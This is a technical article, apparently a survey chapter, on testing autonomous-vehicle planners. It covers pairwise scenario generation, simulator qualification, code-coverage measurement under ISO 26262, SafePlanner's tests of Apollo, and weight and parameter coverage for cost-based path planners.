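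Solving path conditions works best on a single planning cycle. A tester can solve the condition for that cycle and then use a branch-distance search to find starting values that lead to a state satisfying it.

### Drawing values within a combination

Most branches do not need a targeted search, so the tester only has to pick sensible values within each class. Birkemeyer and colleagues argue against using one fixed value per class, since a speed that represents its class well on a straight road may not do so in a sharp bend. They ran simulated tests on 50 versions of an adaptive cruise control with deliberately added faults, dividing each continuous parameter into three ranges. With 80 scenarios covering all pairs, drawing a new random value from the range each time found significantly more faults than using fixed values chosen by experts. A set of only 30 scenarios, which combined just the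 discrete values and drew the continuous ones from their full ranges, did about as well as the fixed values. Results improved further when the generator redrew values, up to 50 times, if no object came into the sensor's view within ten seconds.

*Research on Specific Scenario Generation Methods for Autonomous Driving Simulation Tests* (2023) first covers the combinations of intervals, then draws exact values within each interval according to how often they occur in real traffic. It groups these draws into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a test. This summary follows the description by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*.

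This makes the tests more typical of traffic, but it can reduce branch coverage. In the earlier example with a short class from 5 to 40 m, suppose only 10% of real gaps in the class are below the 25 m threshold. Eight draws by frequency then have a 43% chance of all missing the hard-braking branch, compared with 0.1% for eight uniform draws. Clustering makes a miss even more likely. If one cluster contains gaps of 20, 28 and 33 m, its centre is 27 m, and the tests omit the 20 m gap, which is the only one of the three that would have triggered hard braking.

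### Other vehicles that also decide

The other cars in these tests mostly follow a script. Cavaleri and colleagues show a case in which an automated vehicle avoids a scripted car, but two automated vehicles with the same starts and goals collide because each keeps adjusting to the other. Their tool, EVITA, puts two to eight copies of a driving system into one scenario. It counts an interaction when a vehicle changes its planned trajectory, probably because of another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign. A genetic search favours scenarios with many interactions, interactions unlike those in earlier scenarios, and few vehicles.

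Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest, which searches directly for collisions and traffic violations. On five suburban and motorway maps with a research planner called FrenetiX, EVITA produced more interactions and more types of collision. On one urban map with Apollo, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 types, while DoppelTest found 30 of 4 types. They conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions, but the Apollo results do not fit this well, because DoppelTest's interactions were slightly more varied than EVITA's while its collisions were less varied.

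Automated traffic makes a row's starting values less reliable for combination testing. A car set to "slow" may stop to let the ego vehicle pass, and the tester cannot script it to brake at the right moment without replacing its planner. But because every vehicle runs the planner, one simulation can cover different branches in different copies of the planner.

### When to trust a simulated run

A run can match its row and still be misleading if the simulator is wrong. Goyal and colleagues found cars in CARLA that could brake at more than 15 m/s², well beyond what an ordinary road car can do. With brakes like that, the ego vehicle might avoid situations in which a real one would need its hard-braking branch, so the branch would wrongly appear unreachable. A branch could also fire only because the simulated car ahead stops faster than a real car could.

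ISO/PAS 34506, *Qualification of virtual test environments* (ISO, 2026), sets criteria and procedures for assessing the test environment as a whole. It was published on 7 October 2026 as a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full International Standard. It covers open-loop environments, in which the driving system's output does not affect the simulated traffic, and closed-loop ones, in which it does. Branch tests like those above need a closed loop because the ego vehicle's reactions change the gap. The environments can be pure software or, according to ISO, include real hardware or a real vehicle.

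Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists three levels of qualification: how well the environment performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. The specification supports two new United Nations regulations, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. These require manufacturers to combine evidence from virtual, track and road tests and to show that their test environments are credible.

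The specification does not cover the validation of individual models, such as those for sensors or vehicle dynamics, so a tester who relies on the toy planner's wet-road tests has to show separately that the simulated tyres grip a wet road realistically. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* also explains that under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, every part of a tool chain used to verify safety-critical decisions is subject to tool qualification. For combination testing, that includes the program that turns rows into drives and the one that decides whether a drive matched its row.

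Testers can also repeat a few of the simulated drives on a test track and compare the gap, the speeds and the branch taken at the moment of decision. Comparing only the outcomes would miss some errors, since the ego vehicle can stop safely in both runs even if it brakes hard in one and gently in the other. If the simulator's results vary between runs, a single pair of runs is weak evidence, so testers need to repeat the simulated drive as well.

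## Measuring decision coverage inside a planner's code

A log of positions and speeds shows whether a run created the intended situation. Testers instrument the planner's source code, meaning they add counters to it, to find out which decisions the planner took.

### Counting outcomes while the planner runs

A coverage tool inserts the counters automatically before the compiler builds the program. For the junction check in the target-speed code, the result might look like this:

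```
reached = reached + 1
if junction is near:
    taken = taken + 1
    speed = min(speed, 30)
```

Suppose the planner runs ten times a second during a 50-second drive. If both counters read 500 afterwards, the junction was near in every cycle, so the tester still needs a run in which it is far. The second counter alone would show that the condition was true at least once, but not whether it was ever false.

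For MC/DC, the tool also has to record the outcome of each condition within a decision. *Assisted Coverage Closure* (Nellis, Kesseli and colleagues, 2015) describes RapiCover, a commercial tool that gives every condition and decision its own number for this purpose.

The free tool gcov does similar work for programs built with the GCC compiler. According to GCC's *Invoking gcov*, a build option makes the compiler write a graph of the program's possible jumps and add the counters. Each run adds its counts to those of earlier runs, so a thousand simulated drives produce one total. The program saves its counts just before it exits, so a script that kills the planner at the end of each simulation may lose them. If developers change the planner and the old counts no longer match its structure, the new program ignores them and starts from zero.

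A running total doesn't show which test covered which outcome. For that, the tester has to store the counts of each run separately and add them up later. For the toy planner's six pairwise tests, with one planning cycle per test, the record looks like this:

| Test | Decision outcomes | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car slower, short gap on wet road | 2 | 2 of 8 |
| 2 | car slower, no short gap on wet road, junction near | 2 | 4 of 8 |
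| 3 | same as test 2 | 0 | 4 of 8 |
| 4 | car slower, no short gap on wet road, junction far, lane occupied | 2 | 6 of 8 |
| 5 | car at ego speed | 1 | 7 of 8 |
| 6 | same as test 5 | 0 | 7 of 8 |

Tests 3 and 6 cover new pairs of values but no new decision outcomes, so a tester who wants a quick suite to rerun after every code change could leave them out. Finding the smallest set of tests that keeps the same coverage is NP-complete, as Nellis and colleagues point out, but approximate methods are fast enough in practice.

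Updating the counters also takes time. RapiCover keeps them small to limit the delay, but a planner that finishes its cycles late may also brake late. Testers can check for this by repeating some drives without the counters and comparing the trajectories.

### Choosing the denominator

The six tests never produce a free left lane at the last check, so the planner never overtakes. How large that gap looks depends on what the tester counts:

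| What the tester counts | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Decision outcomes | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |
| Condition outcomes | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Decision outcomes, with overtaking excluded as out of scope | 7 of 7 | 100% |

Compilers can make the denominator even larger. The sample program in GCC's manual has three decisions with six outcomes, and the sample run produces four of them, or 67%. For the same run, gcov counts 16 branches, of which the program took eight, or 50%. The ten extra branches come from five function calls, each of which can return normally or throw an exception. According to the manual, there is no simple way to match these branches to the source code.

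Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Testing for Autonomous Driving Software*, left branch coverage out of their results for this kind of reason: the branches that their tool counted did not match those in the source. They studied Autoware, an open-source driving system with more than 200,000 lines of code, and measured how much of it the developers' own tests executed. For the planning module, they found:

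| What they counted | Covered |
|---|---|
| Packages with tests | 8 of 21 (38.1%) |
| Functions in those packages | 210 of 1,313 (16.0%) |
| Functions with branches in those packages | 125 of 766 (16.3%) |
| Lines inside the 125 covered functions with branches | 90.8% |

Quoting only the last figure would make a mostly untested planner sound well tested. These were unit tests, which call single functions directly, so the low figures don't show what simulated drives would cover. Some of the code the tests missed would also be hard to reach by changing traffic. For example, one uncovered branch in Autoware's localisation module handles motion sensor messages that arrive too late.

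### Investigating uncovered code

An outcome may stay uncovered because of a forgotten requirement, a vague one, a feature that nobody asked for, or unreachable code. Nellis and colleagues consider telling these causes apart to be the slow and expensive part of the work. They connected RapiCover to FShell, a tool based on a model checker. FShell searches for inputs that produce each uncovered outcome. If it proves that no such inputs exist, the tester can remove the outcome from the denominator of the coverage percentage. Nellis and colleagues call the resulting percentage effective coverage.

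One experiment applied FShell to the software that locks a car's transmission in park, about 4,000 lines of C. A hundred random tests reached 28.4% MC/DC. In eight hours, FShell added seven tests and raised coverage to 33.6%. A random search over the same time tried 6,092 tests, kept the 13 that added coverage, and reached 31.9%. FShell could only search two control cycles ahead in the time available, so much of the remaining code may have been reachable in longer runs.

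The inputs that FShell finds are not complete test cases, because an engineer still has to add the expected results.

### What ISO 26262 asks for, and the cost of MC/DC

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 as the baseline for functional safety in production road vehicles. A companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, extends it to AI components. Under ISO 26262, developers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. The level tends to be higher for a vehicle without a driver because nobody on board can correct the planner's mistakes.

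The level determines which coverage criteria the standard recommends. Nellis and colleagues summarise the 2011 edition as follows:

| Criterion | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | highly recommended | highly recommended | recommended | recommended |
| Branch coverage | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| MC/DC | recommended | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |

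Statement coverage drops to "recommended" at the higher levels because branch coverage already includes it. Parasoft, which sells testing tools, places the 2018 edition's recommendations in Part 6, clause 9.4.4, and describes 100% coverage as the norm for safety-critical software. When developers combine the tested units, the standard also recommends checking that the tests call every function and execute every call. LDRA's *function and call coverage* lists this check as recommended for levels A and B and strongly recommended for C and D.

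NASA's *SWE-219* is stricter. It requires 100% MC/DC for all safety-critical software components, and any exception needs approval and a stated reason. NASA expects developers to do most of this work in unit tests, where they can set a function's inputs directly. A tester who uses only simulated drives has to create every condition by arranging traffic, which is much harder.

The cost of MC/DC is less certain than NIST's figure of 85% to 90% or more of the development budget suggests, because that figure probably includes a great deal of other work. Slides from a talk by NIST (2016) also cite a NASA report, but for the claim that testing as a whole takes more than 85% of development cost in civil aviation. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods in Testing* (2016) likewise puts all testing at up to 90% or more for critical applications such as aviation. In the abstract of a study of combination testing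 and MC/DC, Kuhn and Kacker say only that generating tests for high MC/DC can be very expensive and time-consuming.

Nellis and colleagues cite a 2012 industry estimate of $100 per line of code for full coverage testing. At that rate, testing a system the size of Autoware would cost more than $20 million, so developers have good reason to decide early which parts need MC/DC.

### How Apollo's planner is organised

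SafePlanner, the test framework by Kim and colleagues, shows what decision coverage looks like for a large planner. They tested Baidu Apollo 7.0, whose planner works at three levels:

- A scene is the general situation, such as following a lane or turning right at a traffic light. Apollo has 14 scenes and selects one in every planning cycle.
- A stage is one step within a scene, such as creeping forward during the right turn.
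- A task does the detailed work within a stage. Some tasks decide how to respond to obstacles, and others optimise the points of the trajectory.

Apollo's developers call a scene a "scenario", a word that has a different meaning in testing. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (2025) explains that Apollo computes trajectories only for the active scene, while Autoware runs its lane-driving and parking logic in parallel and then selects one result. A coverage report for Autoware may therefore include decisions in the parking logic even if the vehicle never used the result, whereas a test of Apollo has to enter a scene before it can cover the decisions in it.

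Kim and colleagues read Apollo's code and found 80 possible transitions between scenes, counting staying in the same scene as a transition. An intersection scene normally leads back to lane following and never directly to another kind of intersection scene, so a drive through two kinds of intersection has to return to lane following in between.

Only 30 of the 80 transitions were testable, and these involve 8 of the 14 scenes. The simulator's maps lacked the annotations that Apollo needs for yield signs, parking spaces, pulling out from the roadside and dead ends. Other scenes, such as pulling over at the destination, required a different configuration.

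### From 30 transitions to 20,635 tests

Kim and colleagues modelled traffic as a single other vehicle travelling in the same direction as the ego vehicle. It could start in any of eight positions around the ego vehicle. It could then hold its speed, accelerate or brake, while cutting in, moving out or keeping its lane, which gives 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 behaviours. The researchers removed those unlikely to interfere with the ego vehicle, such as braking behind it, and kept 32, four for each position.

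Pairing each of 30 transitions with each of 32 behaviours would give 960 combinations, but Kim and colleagues used 712 starting scenarios, probably because some roads have no neighbouring lane for the other car. They also added starting scenarios that increased code coverage, so the final coverage figure partly reflects tests chosen to raise it.

In combination testing terms, this is a nearly complete crossing of two parameters with many values each. A genetic search then repeatedly changed the other car's position, manoeuvre and initial speed (from standstill to the 40 km/h limit) and kept the scenarios with the best scores. The score combined the average distance between the two vehicles with how far the ego vehicle deviated from the centre and direction of its lane. It did not include decision coverage, so the search selected for poor driving rather than for new branches.

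SafePlanner counted a run as hazardous if the ego vehicle collided, stood still for too long or failed its mission, for example by not stopping after an emergency-stop command. Of the 20,635 tests, 520 were hazardous. Kim and colleagues sorted these into 156 distinct cases and traced them to 15 root causes, 14 of them previously unknown.

| Type of error | Root causes | Hazardous tests | Example |
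|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory optimisation | 6 | 206 | brakes too gently behind a stopped car |
| Configuration, alone or with another error | 4 | 186 | cannot change lanes because of a distance limit |
| Missing function | 4 | 74 | stays behind a stopped car near an intersection |
| Design | 1 | 54 | does not stop after an emergency-stop command |

In the braking example, Apollo detected the stopped car about 20 metres away and could have stopped within about 6.5 metres at full braking. It hit the car because the optimiser, which also aims for a comfortable ride, did not allow full braking. A test can cover every decision outcome leading up to such a collision. The optimisation errors and the missing functions, which have no branches to cover, together account for 280 of the 520 hazardous tests.

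The distance limit is a better example of a branch problem. Apollo allows a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes are close enough together. With lanes 3.5 m wide and a margin of 0.3 m, the limit was 3.8 m, but on one road the measured distance was 3.88 m. The planner never prepared the lane change, so the car missed its turn and stopped without notifying anyone. Changing the other car's speed or position could not have satisfied the condition there, because it depends on the map.

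Kim and colleagues patched all four causes in the configuration row. The failures disappeared, and they saw no side effects in later tests.

### What the 63% covers

SafePlanner's tests covered 83.63% of functions and 63.22% of decisions. Function coverage is higher partly because a single call covers a function, however many decisions it contains.

Both percentages describe only part of the planner. Kim and colleagues counted the scene-selection code and the scene, stage and trajectory modules, but left out many helper classes. They also excluded unreachable code, code that runs only after a configuration change, and situations outside the scope of their tests. If, for example, the tests covered 632 of 1,000 counted decision outcomes, and the exclusions had removed another 300 uncovered outcomes, coverage would be 63.2% of the counted outcomes but only 49% of the whole. Anyone comparing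 SafePlanner with another tool would need to apply the same exclusions to both.

Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps mainly to initialisation failures, system errors and planner parameters, rather than to a lack of variety in the scenarios. That is plausible for much of the code, but using only one other vehicle is a severe limit. Even the toy planner reaches "wait for the lane" only when there is a slower car ahead and another car in the left lane, so a search with one other vehicle cannot cover that branch, however long it runs.

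Uncovered decisions can reveal behavior that failure checks miss. The coverage results revealed that the configured vehicle always skipped the creeping stage, because it moved off too fast. The skipped stage is not among the 15 root causes because a vehicle can complete the turn without creeping and still pass all three failure checks.

Kim and colleagues could arguably have used their own rule to exclude the creeping stage as code that needs a configuration change. That would have raised their coverage percentage and removed the clue from the report. It is safer to publish coverage with and without exclusions and to list the excluded code.

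By contrast, coverage would not reveal the stop-sign deadlock, which accounts for 48 of the hazardous tests. After a failed lane change, a new route made Apollo delete its planning history and select a scene again, which left the vehicle stuck at the line. Every decision in this sequence can have the same outcome in a harmless drive. Counting scene transitions would not help either, since Apollo also changes from the stop-sign scene to lane following after every successful stop. To distinguish the deadlock from a successful stop, the tester would have to record what caused the transition, which in the deadlock was the new route.

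### Nine hours with and without SafePlanner's components

Kim and colleagues also ran SafePlanner for nine hours against three simpler versions. One replaced the planned starting scenarios with random ones, one dropped the genetic search, and one did both.

| Method | Distinct bugs found |
|---|---|
| SafePlanner | 10 |
| Random starting scenarios, with genetic search | 7 |
| Planned starting scenarios, without genetic search | 7 |
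| Random only | 4 |

The random version found no new bugs after three hours, while SafePlanner was still finding them at around seven hours. Both components therefore seem to help. But the counts are small and all four methods involve random choices, so a difference of three bugs could partly be luck. Repeating each nine-hour run several times would show how much the results vary.

The comparison counted bugs, not coverage, so it does not show that random sampling reaches fewer branches. Random tests might cover almost as many decisions and still miss failures, such as the stop-sign deadlock, that need an unusual sequence. To find out, a tester would have to plot decision coverage against time for all four methods, with the same denominator.

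### Tracing each scenario to the transitions it exercises

SafePlanner builds each starting scenario around a transition that Kim and colleagues found in the code. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) start from a hazard analysis instead. They propose linking every test scenario to its combination of value classes, the malfunctions it could reveal, and the state transitions it exercises. An auditor could then look up any transition and find the tests that exercise it.

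The state machine has six states, from normal driving through risk assessment and an emergency manoeuvre to the response after a crash. The proposed test set starts with boundary values and adds a covering array of strength 2 or 3. It then adds tests for each malfunction, and more wherever the risk is high.

They demonstrated the wider framework on a truck blocking a T-junction, running 1,880 simulations over dense grids of parameter values rather than using such a test set. The largest grid covered 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision on a dry road. In most of them, the vehicle could either avoid the truck or not even reduce the impact. It crashed but could reduce the impact in only 22 combinations, or 1.9%. A random sample of 25 combinations would have about a 62% chance of missing this state, so a tester who wants to cover a rare transition has to choose parameter values that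 target it.

Arab and colleagues report 100% coverage of hazards, unsafe control actions and parameter combinations, but no figure for transitions. These percentages count only the items identified in their own analysis, so a hazard they overlooked would not lower the score. More importantly for branch coverage, the state machine describes how the emergency manoeuvre should work and is not part of a planner's code. A simulation can therefore exercise a transition in the model without testing the planner's branch for it.

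A tester with access to the code can apply the same idea to the planner by recording the expected and actual stages of each run. For Apollo's right turn, the record would list "stop, creep, drive through" as expected and "stop, drive through" as observed. The tester would then see after the first right-turn test that the creep stage was missing, without waiting for the final coverage report.

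## Planners that choose by weighted costs

A planner that chooses by cost gives the tester much less to log than Apollo's named stages do. In every cycle it generates candidate paths, calculates a cost for each one with the same formula, and takes the cheapest. For an ego vehicle behind a slow car, a small version could look like this:

```
lowest = infinity
for each path in candidates:
    cost = w_delay * path.seconds_lost
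         + w_side  * path.sideways_acceleration
    if path.top_speed > speed_limit:
        cost = cost + w_limit
    if cost < lowest:
        lowest = cost
        best = path
drive best
```

Suppose the weights are `w_delay` = 1, `w_side` = 2 and `w_limit` = 5, and the planner compares three candidates:

| Candidate | Seconds lost | Sideways acceleration | Above the limit | Cost | Cost if `w_side` = 6 | Cost if `w_limit` = 0 |
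|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 7 | 0 m/s² | no | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Overtake within the limit | 2 | 1 m/s² | no | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Overtake above the limit | 0 | 3 m/s² | yes | 11 | 23 | 6 |

With the original weights, the planner overtakes within the limit. This one cycle executes every line and produces every decision outcome. The speed check is false for the first two candidates and true for the third, and the cost check is true for the first two and false for the third. MC/DC is also complete because each decision has only one condition. But a tester who stops at 100% coverage will never see the planner stay behind.

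Laurent and Arcaini (2021) argue in *Shake Those System Parameters!* that, for any system that combines several criteria in one mathematical function, simple tests can satisfy the classic structural coverage criteria while covering only one type of decision.

### When a weight can change the choice

Raising `w_side` from 2 to 6 makes staying behind the lowest-cost option. Overtaking within the limit costs 2 + `w_side` and staying behind costs 7, so the planner's preference between them switches at `w_side` = 5, where the costs are equal.

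Changing `w_limit` has no such effect here. Overtaking above the limit costs 6 + `w_limit`, so even when `w_limit` is 0, the planner rejects it in favor of the path that costs 4.

A weight also has no effect if it adds the same amount to every candidate. If the ego vehicle enters a 30 km/h zone at 50 km/h, every candidate starts above the limit and pays the same penalty. In general, multiplying weight *wᵢ* by *K* changes the cost difference between two paths *A* and *B* by

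(*K* − 1) · *wᵢ* · (*fᵢ*(*A*) − *fᵢ*(*B*)),

where *fᵢ* is the quantity that the weight multiplies, such as seconds lost. If *fᵢ* is equal for all candidates, their ranking stays the same. If it differs, the ranking may change, but the example with `w_limit` = 0 shows that it doesn't have to.

### Weight coverage and its likeness to MC/DC

In 2019, Laurent and colleagues turned this into a coverage criterion. Let *P* be the planner with its original weights and *P′* the same planner with a different value for *wᵢ* only. A scenario *s* covers *wᵢ* under a measure *M* if some such value gives

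*M*(*P*(*s*)) ≠ *M*(*P′*(*s*)).

*M* can be the path itself or something calculated from it, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle. A test suite covers the weight if at least one of its scenarios does.

Laurent and colleagues compare weight coverage to MC/DC. MC/DC requires each condition to change the outcome of its decision, and weight coverage requires each weight to change the path. The analogy is limited because a condition has only one other value, while a weight has infinitely many. MC/DC also compares different tests of one program, whereas weight coverage compares different programs on one test, and the car will run only one of those programs.

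A suite can therefore cover every weight while the original planner always does the same thing. If the path above the limit needed a sideways acceleration of only 1 m/s², it would cost 7, and the planner would still overtake within the limit. Raising `w_side` to 6 or setting `w_delay` to 0 would make it stay behind, and setting `w_limit` to 0 would make it overtake above the limit. This one scenario would cover all three weights, although the original planner would not stay behind in it. Laurent and colleagues call their criterion a minimal condition for testing a planner, and a tester who wants to see every action also has to track which actions the planner takes.

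### Six weights, 42 mutants and ten scenarios

The experiment used an industrial planner that generates short paths from the front of the car to a grid of points ahead and selects the one with the lowest weighted cost. One of its six weights multiplies the largest sideways acceleration along the path. The other five are fixed penalties that the planner adds when a quantity exceeds a limit.

Laurent and colleagues multiplied each weight in turn by 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 10, which gave 42 mutants. These mutants serve only to disturb the planner's choices, whereas mutants usually imitate programming errors. Running the mutants and the original planner in ten scenarios took 430 simulations. The researchers designed nine of the scenarios by hand and found the tenth by searching for dangerous situations.

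There was no obvious pass/fail rule, because a car can drive badly without crashing, or crash although it took the best available path. They used three oracles to decide whether a mutant had behaved differently:

- The path oracle compares the ego vehicle's position at each moment.
- The safety oracle compares the smallest distance to any other object during the drive.
- The comfort oracle compares the largest acceleration.

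Each oracle had a threshold of zero, so any difference counted. The table shows how many of the ten scenarios covered each weight.

| What the weight penalises | Path oracle | Safety oracle | Comfort oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration, in proportion | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Sideways acceleration above a threshold | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Speed above the limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Acceleration above a threshold | 8 | 3 | 1 |
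| Braking above a threshold | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Curvature above a threshold | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The suite covered all six weights under the path oracle and four under each of the other oracles. The full score is fragile because two of the weights were each covered by only one scenario.

The speed-limit weight mattered only when two objects crossed closely in front of the car and the researchers removed the penalty completely. The car then got out of danger faster, but its smallest distance to the objects stayed the same, so the safety oracle gave the same result.

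Changing the curvature weight altered the path only when the ego vehicle was between a slowing car ahead and a faster one behind. Laurent and colleagues explain that a weaker penalty allowed a more sudden and safer change of direction. But in their results, only a tenfold increase in the weight altered a path, which doesn't fit this explanation. The scenario still covers the weight, but the reason is unclear.

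More complicated situations generally covered more weights. The best situation under the comfort oracle, a right turn across an oncoming vehicle's path (the planner drives on the left), covered three. Some mutants accelerated harder to cross first, while others accelerated less and let the vehicle pass. A straight drive with an oncoming vehicle in the other lane covered no weights under any oracle, and Laurent and colleagues would remove it from the suite. That seems too strict, because a planner that swerves for no reason on an open road would fail this test, and such a fault need not involve a weight.

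For the path oracle alone, three of the ten scenarios cover all six weights: the two crossing objects, the car caught between two others, and an approach to a slowing vehicle.

### How many mutants the tester needs

Large changes to a weight had more effect than small ones. The next table shows how many of the six mutants with each multiplier behaved differently in at least one scenario.

| Multiplier | Path oracle | Safety oracle | Comfort oracle |
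|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| All 42 mutants | 21 | 16 | 7 |

The definition depends on whether *any* other value changes the path, and nobody can try them all. Laurent and colleagues consider seven multipliers a good substitute because the planner's cost function is linear. For the path oracle, one can use just two multipliers, 0 and 10.

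Each candidate path's cost changes linearly with a weight, so the chosen path costs no more than a given rival over one unbroken range of that weight. If the planner chooses the same path with the weight at zero and at ten times its original value, it also chooses that path at every value in between. The same is true of a whole drive if the simulator repeats exactly, because the vehicle's situation stays the same until the planner first makes a different choice. With this shortcut, the experiment would have needed 130 simulations instead of 430. The shortcut doesn't work for the safety and comfort oracles, because two different paths can have the same smallest distance or largest acceleration.

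If the planner logs the quantities in the formula for every candidate, the tester does not need mutants. A script can recalculate the costs from one drive with other weights and find the first cycle in which the choice changes. In the toy example, it would find the switch at `w_side` = 5 without another simulation. The tester still has to rerun the drive to learn what happens after the choice changes. The method also requires the planner to generate the same candidates whatever the weights, which a planner that shapes its paths with a numerical optimiser may not do.

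Weights above ten times their original values remain untested, but Laurent and colleagues doubt that coverage gained at those values would mean much. A weight that matters only after such a large change has very little influence on the decision.

### Searching for scenarios that cover a weight

A tester who finds an uncovered weight needs a scenario in which that weight matters. *Achieving Weight Coverage for an Autonomous Driving System with Search-based Test Generation* (2020) automates the search for such scenarios. Tang and colleagues describe a single-weight approach, which looks for scenarios that cover one chosen weight, and a multi-weight approach, which uses a multi-objective search to cover several at once.

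Such a search needs a score that improves before the path changes. The cost margin does this and plays the same role as branch distance, whereas the path difference stays at zero until the planner makes a different choice. Suppose the tester creates a mutant planner by doubling `w_side` to 4. Staying behind then costs 7 and overtaking within the limit costs 6, so the margin is 1. If the car ahead is slightly faster, so that staying behind loses only 6.5 seconds, the margin falls to 0.5. If staying behind loses 5.5 seconds, the mutant stays behind while the original planner still overtakes, so the scenario covers the weight.

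*Generating Intended Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Arcaini, Castellano and colleagues, 2021), from the same research group, describes a search for different types of manoeuvre, such as turning while accelerating. This search comes closer to covering actions, which weight coverage alone can miss. Tang and colleagues also report a method that removes road users from a failing scenario as long as the failure still occurs, which makes the cause easier to find.

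### Changed weights as a test of avoidable collisions

Changing weights can also help with the oracle problem of distinguishing avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. In *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*, Calò, Liu and colleagues (2020) regard a collision as avoidable if the same planner with other weights does not crash in the same scenario. Their genetic search varies the scenario and the alternative weights together to maximize the difference in danger between the two versions of the planner and minimize the difference between their weights.

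The new weights may prevent one collision but not others, so Calò and colleagues also searched for weights that prevent several collisions at once. They concluded that no single configuration is best, and the group rebuilt the planner to change its weights while driving. A tester would have to mutate the rule that sets the weights for such a planner, because the weights no longer have one original value.

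Reconfiguration can also miss an avoidable collision, because some compromises never win under a weighted sum. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora point out that this happens even in simple planning problems. Suppose the planner considers only delay and sideways acceleration:

| Candidate | Seconds lost | Sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 8 | 0 m/s² |
| Overtake gently | 5 | 2 m/s² |
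| Overtake sharply | 0 | 4 m/s² |

The average cost of the first and last candidates is 4 `w_delay` + 2 `w_side`, while the cost of the gentle path is 5 `w_delay` + 2 `w_side`. At least one of those two candidates therefore has a lower cost than the gentle path, whatever positive weights the designer chooses. If only the gentle path were safe, the planner would crash with every set of weights, and the collision would wrongly seem unavoidable. Wilde and colleagues propose using the largest weighted term instead of the sum. With `w_delay` = 1 and `w_side` = 2, the three costs would then be 8, 5 and 8, and the planner would choose the gentle path.

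*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) judges avoidability without changing the planner. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the ego vehicle had either at least 5 m of space to the side or a clear road ahead longer than its stopping distance. The stopping distance is *v*²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 m, or about 16 m at 50 km/h. This rule takes much less computation than a search over weights, but *Teach-to-Crash* treats it only as weak evidence of a fault that developers can correct. The assumed braking of 6.5 m/s² may be too strong for a wet road.

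### From weights to thresholds and rules

Most planners mix cost formulas with rules, and rules have parameters too. *Parameter Coverage for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems under Uncertainty* (Laurent, Klikovits and colleagues, 2023) extends the criterion to both cost components and decision thresholds. A scenario covers a parameter if changing the parameter's value changes the simulation results.

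The rule-based toy planner from the earlier sections brakes hard behind a slower car if the gap is below 25 m and the road is wet. With a gap of 20 m on a wet road, lowering the threshold to 15 m stops the hard braking, so the scenario covers the threshold. On a dry road, changing the threshold has no effect because the planner never brakes hard.

Testers need to choose the size of a change more carefully for a threshold than for a cost weight. With a gap of 100 m on a wet road, multiplying the threshold by ten, to 250 m, makes the planner suddenly brake hard. The scenario then formally covers the threshold, although no developer would choose 250 m. Testers should use only values that a developer might plausibly set.

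Testing only the two extreme values of a parameter can also miss a decision when the parameter is a threshold. Suppose a brisk path costs 3 and reaches a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², while a gentle path costs 5 and reaches 1 m/s². The planner adds a penalty of 4 to any path whose sideways acceleration exceeds the threshold. It chooses the gentle path only if the threshold is at least 1 m/s² but below 3 m/s², because a lower threshold penalizes both paths and a higher one penalizes neither.

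| Threshold | Brisk path | Gentle path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 7 | 9 | brisk |
| 2 m/s² | 7 | 5 | gentle |
| 4 m/s² (original) | 3 | 5 | brisk |
| 40 m/s² | 3 | 5 | brisk |

Halving the original threshold has an effect, but multiplying it by 0 or 10 does not. Intermediate multipliers are therefore worth the extra testing for thresholds.

According to Laurent and Arcaini, perturbing parameters helps explain why the system made a decision. An engineer learns little from a log that lists only "overtake". If the log also records that the planner would have stayed behind with `w_side` above 5, the engineer can see that the choice depended on how the designer balanced comfort against delay.

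### When identical runs differ

In their 2023 article, Laurent and colleagues test the criterion on Autonomoose, a research driving system from the University of Waterloo. Simulators for such systems do not give exactly the same results each time. If the smallest distance to another car varies by a few centimetres between identical runs, a safety oracle with a threshold of zero will report a difference for every mutant, and every parameter will count as covered. The team therefore runs each simulation several times and uses statistical methods to decide whether the results really differ.

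Suppose the tester runs the original and a mutant five times each, and all five distances from one version are larger than all five from the other. If the change had no effect, the probability of this would be 2/C(10, 5) = 2/252, or 0.8%. With three runs each, it would be 2/20, or 10%, which is weak evidence that the change had an effect.

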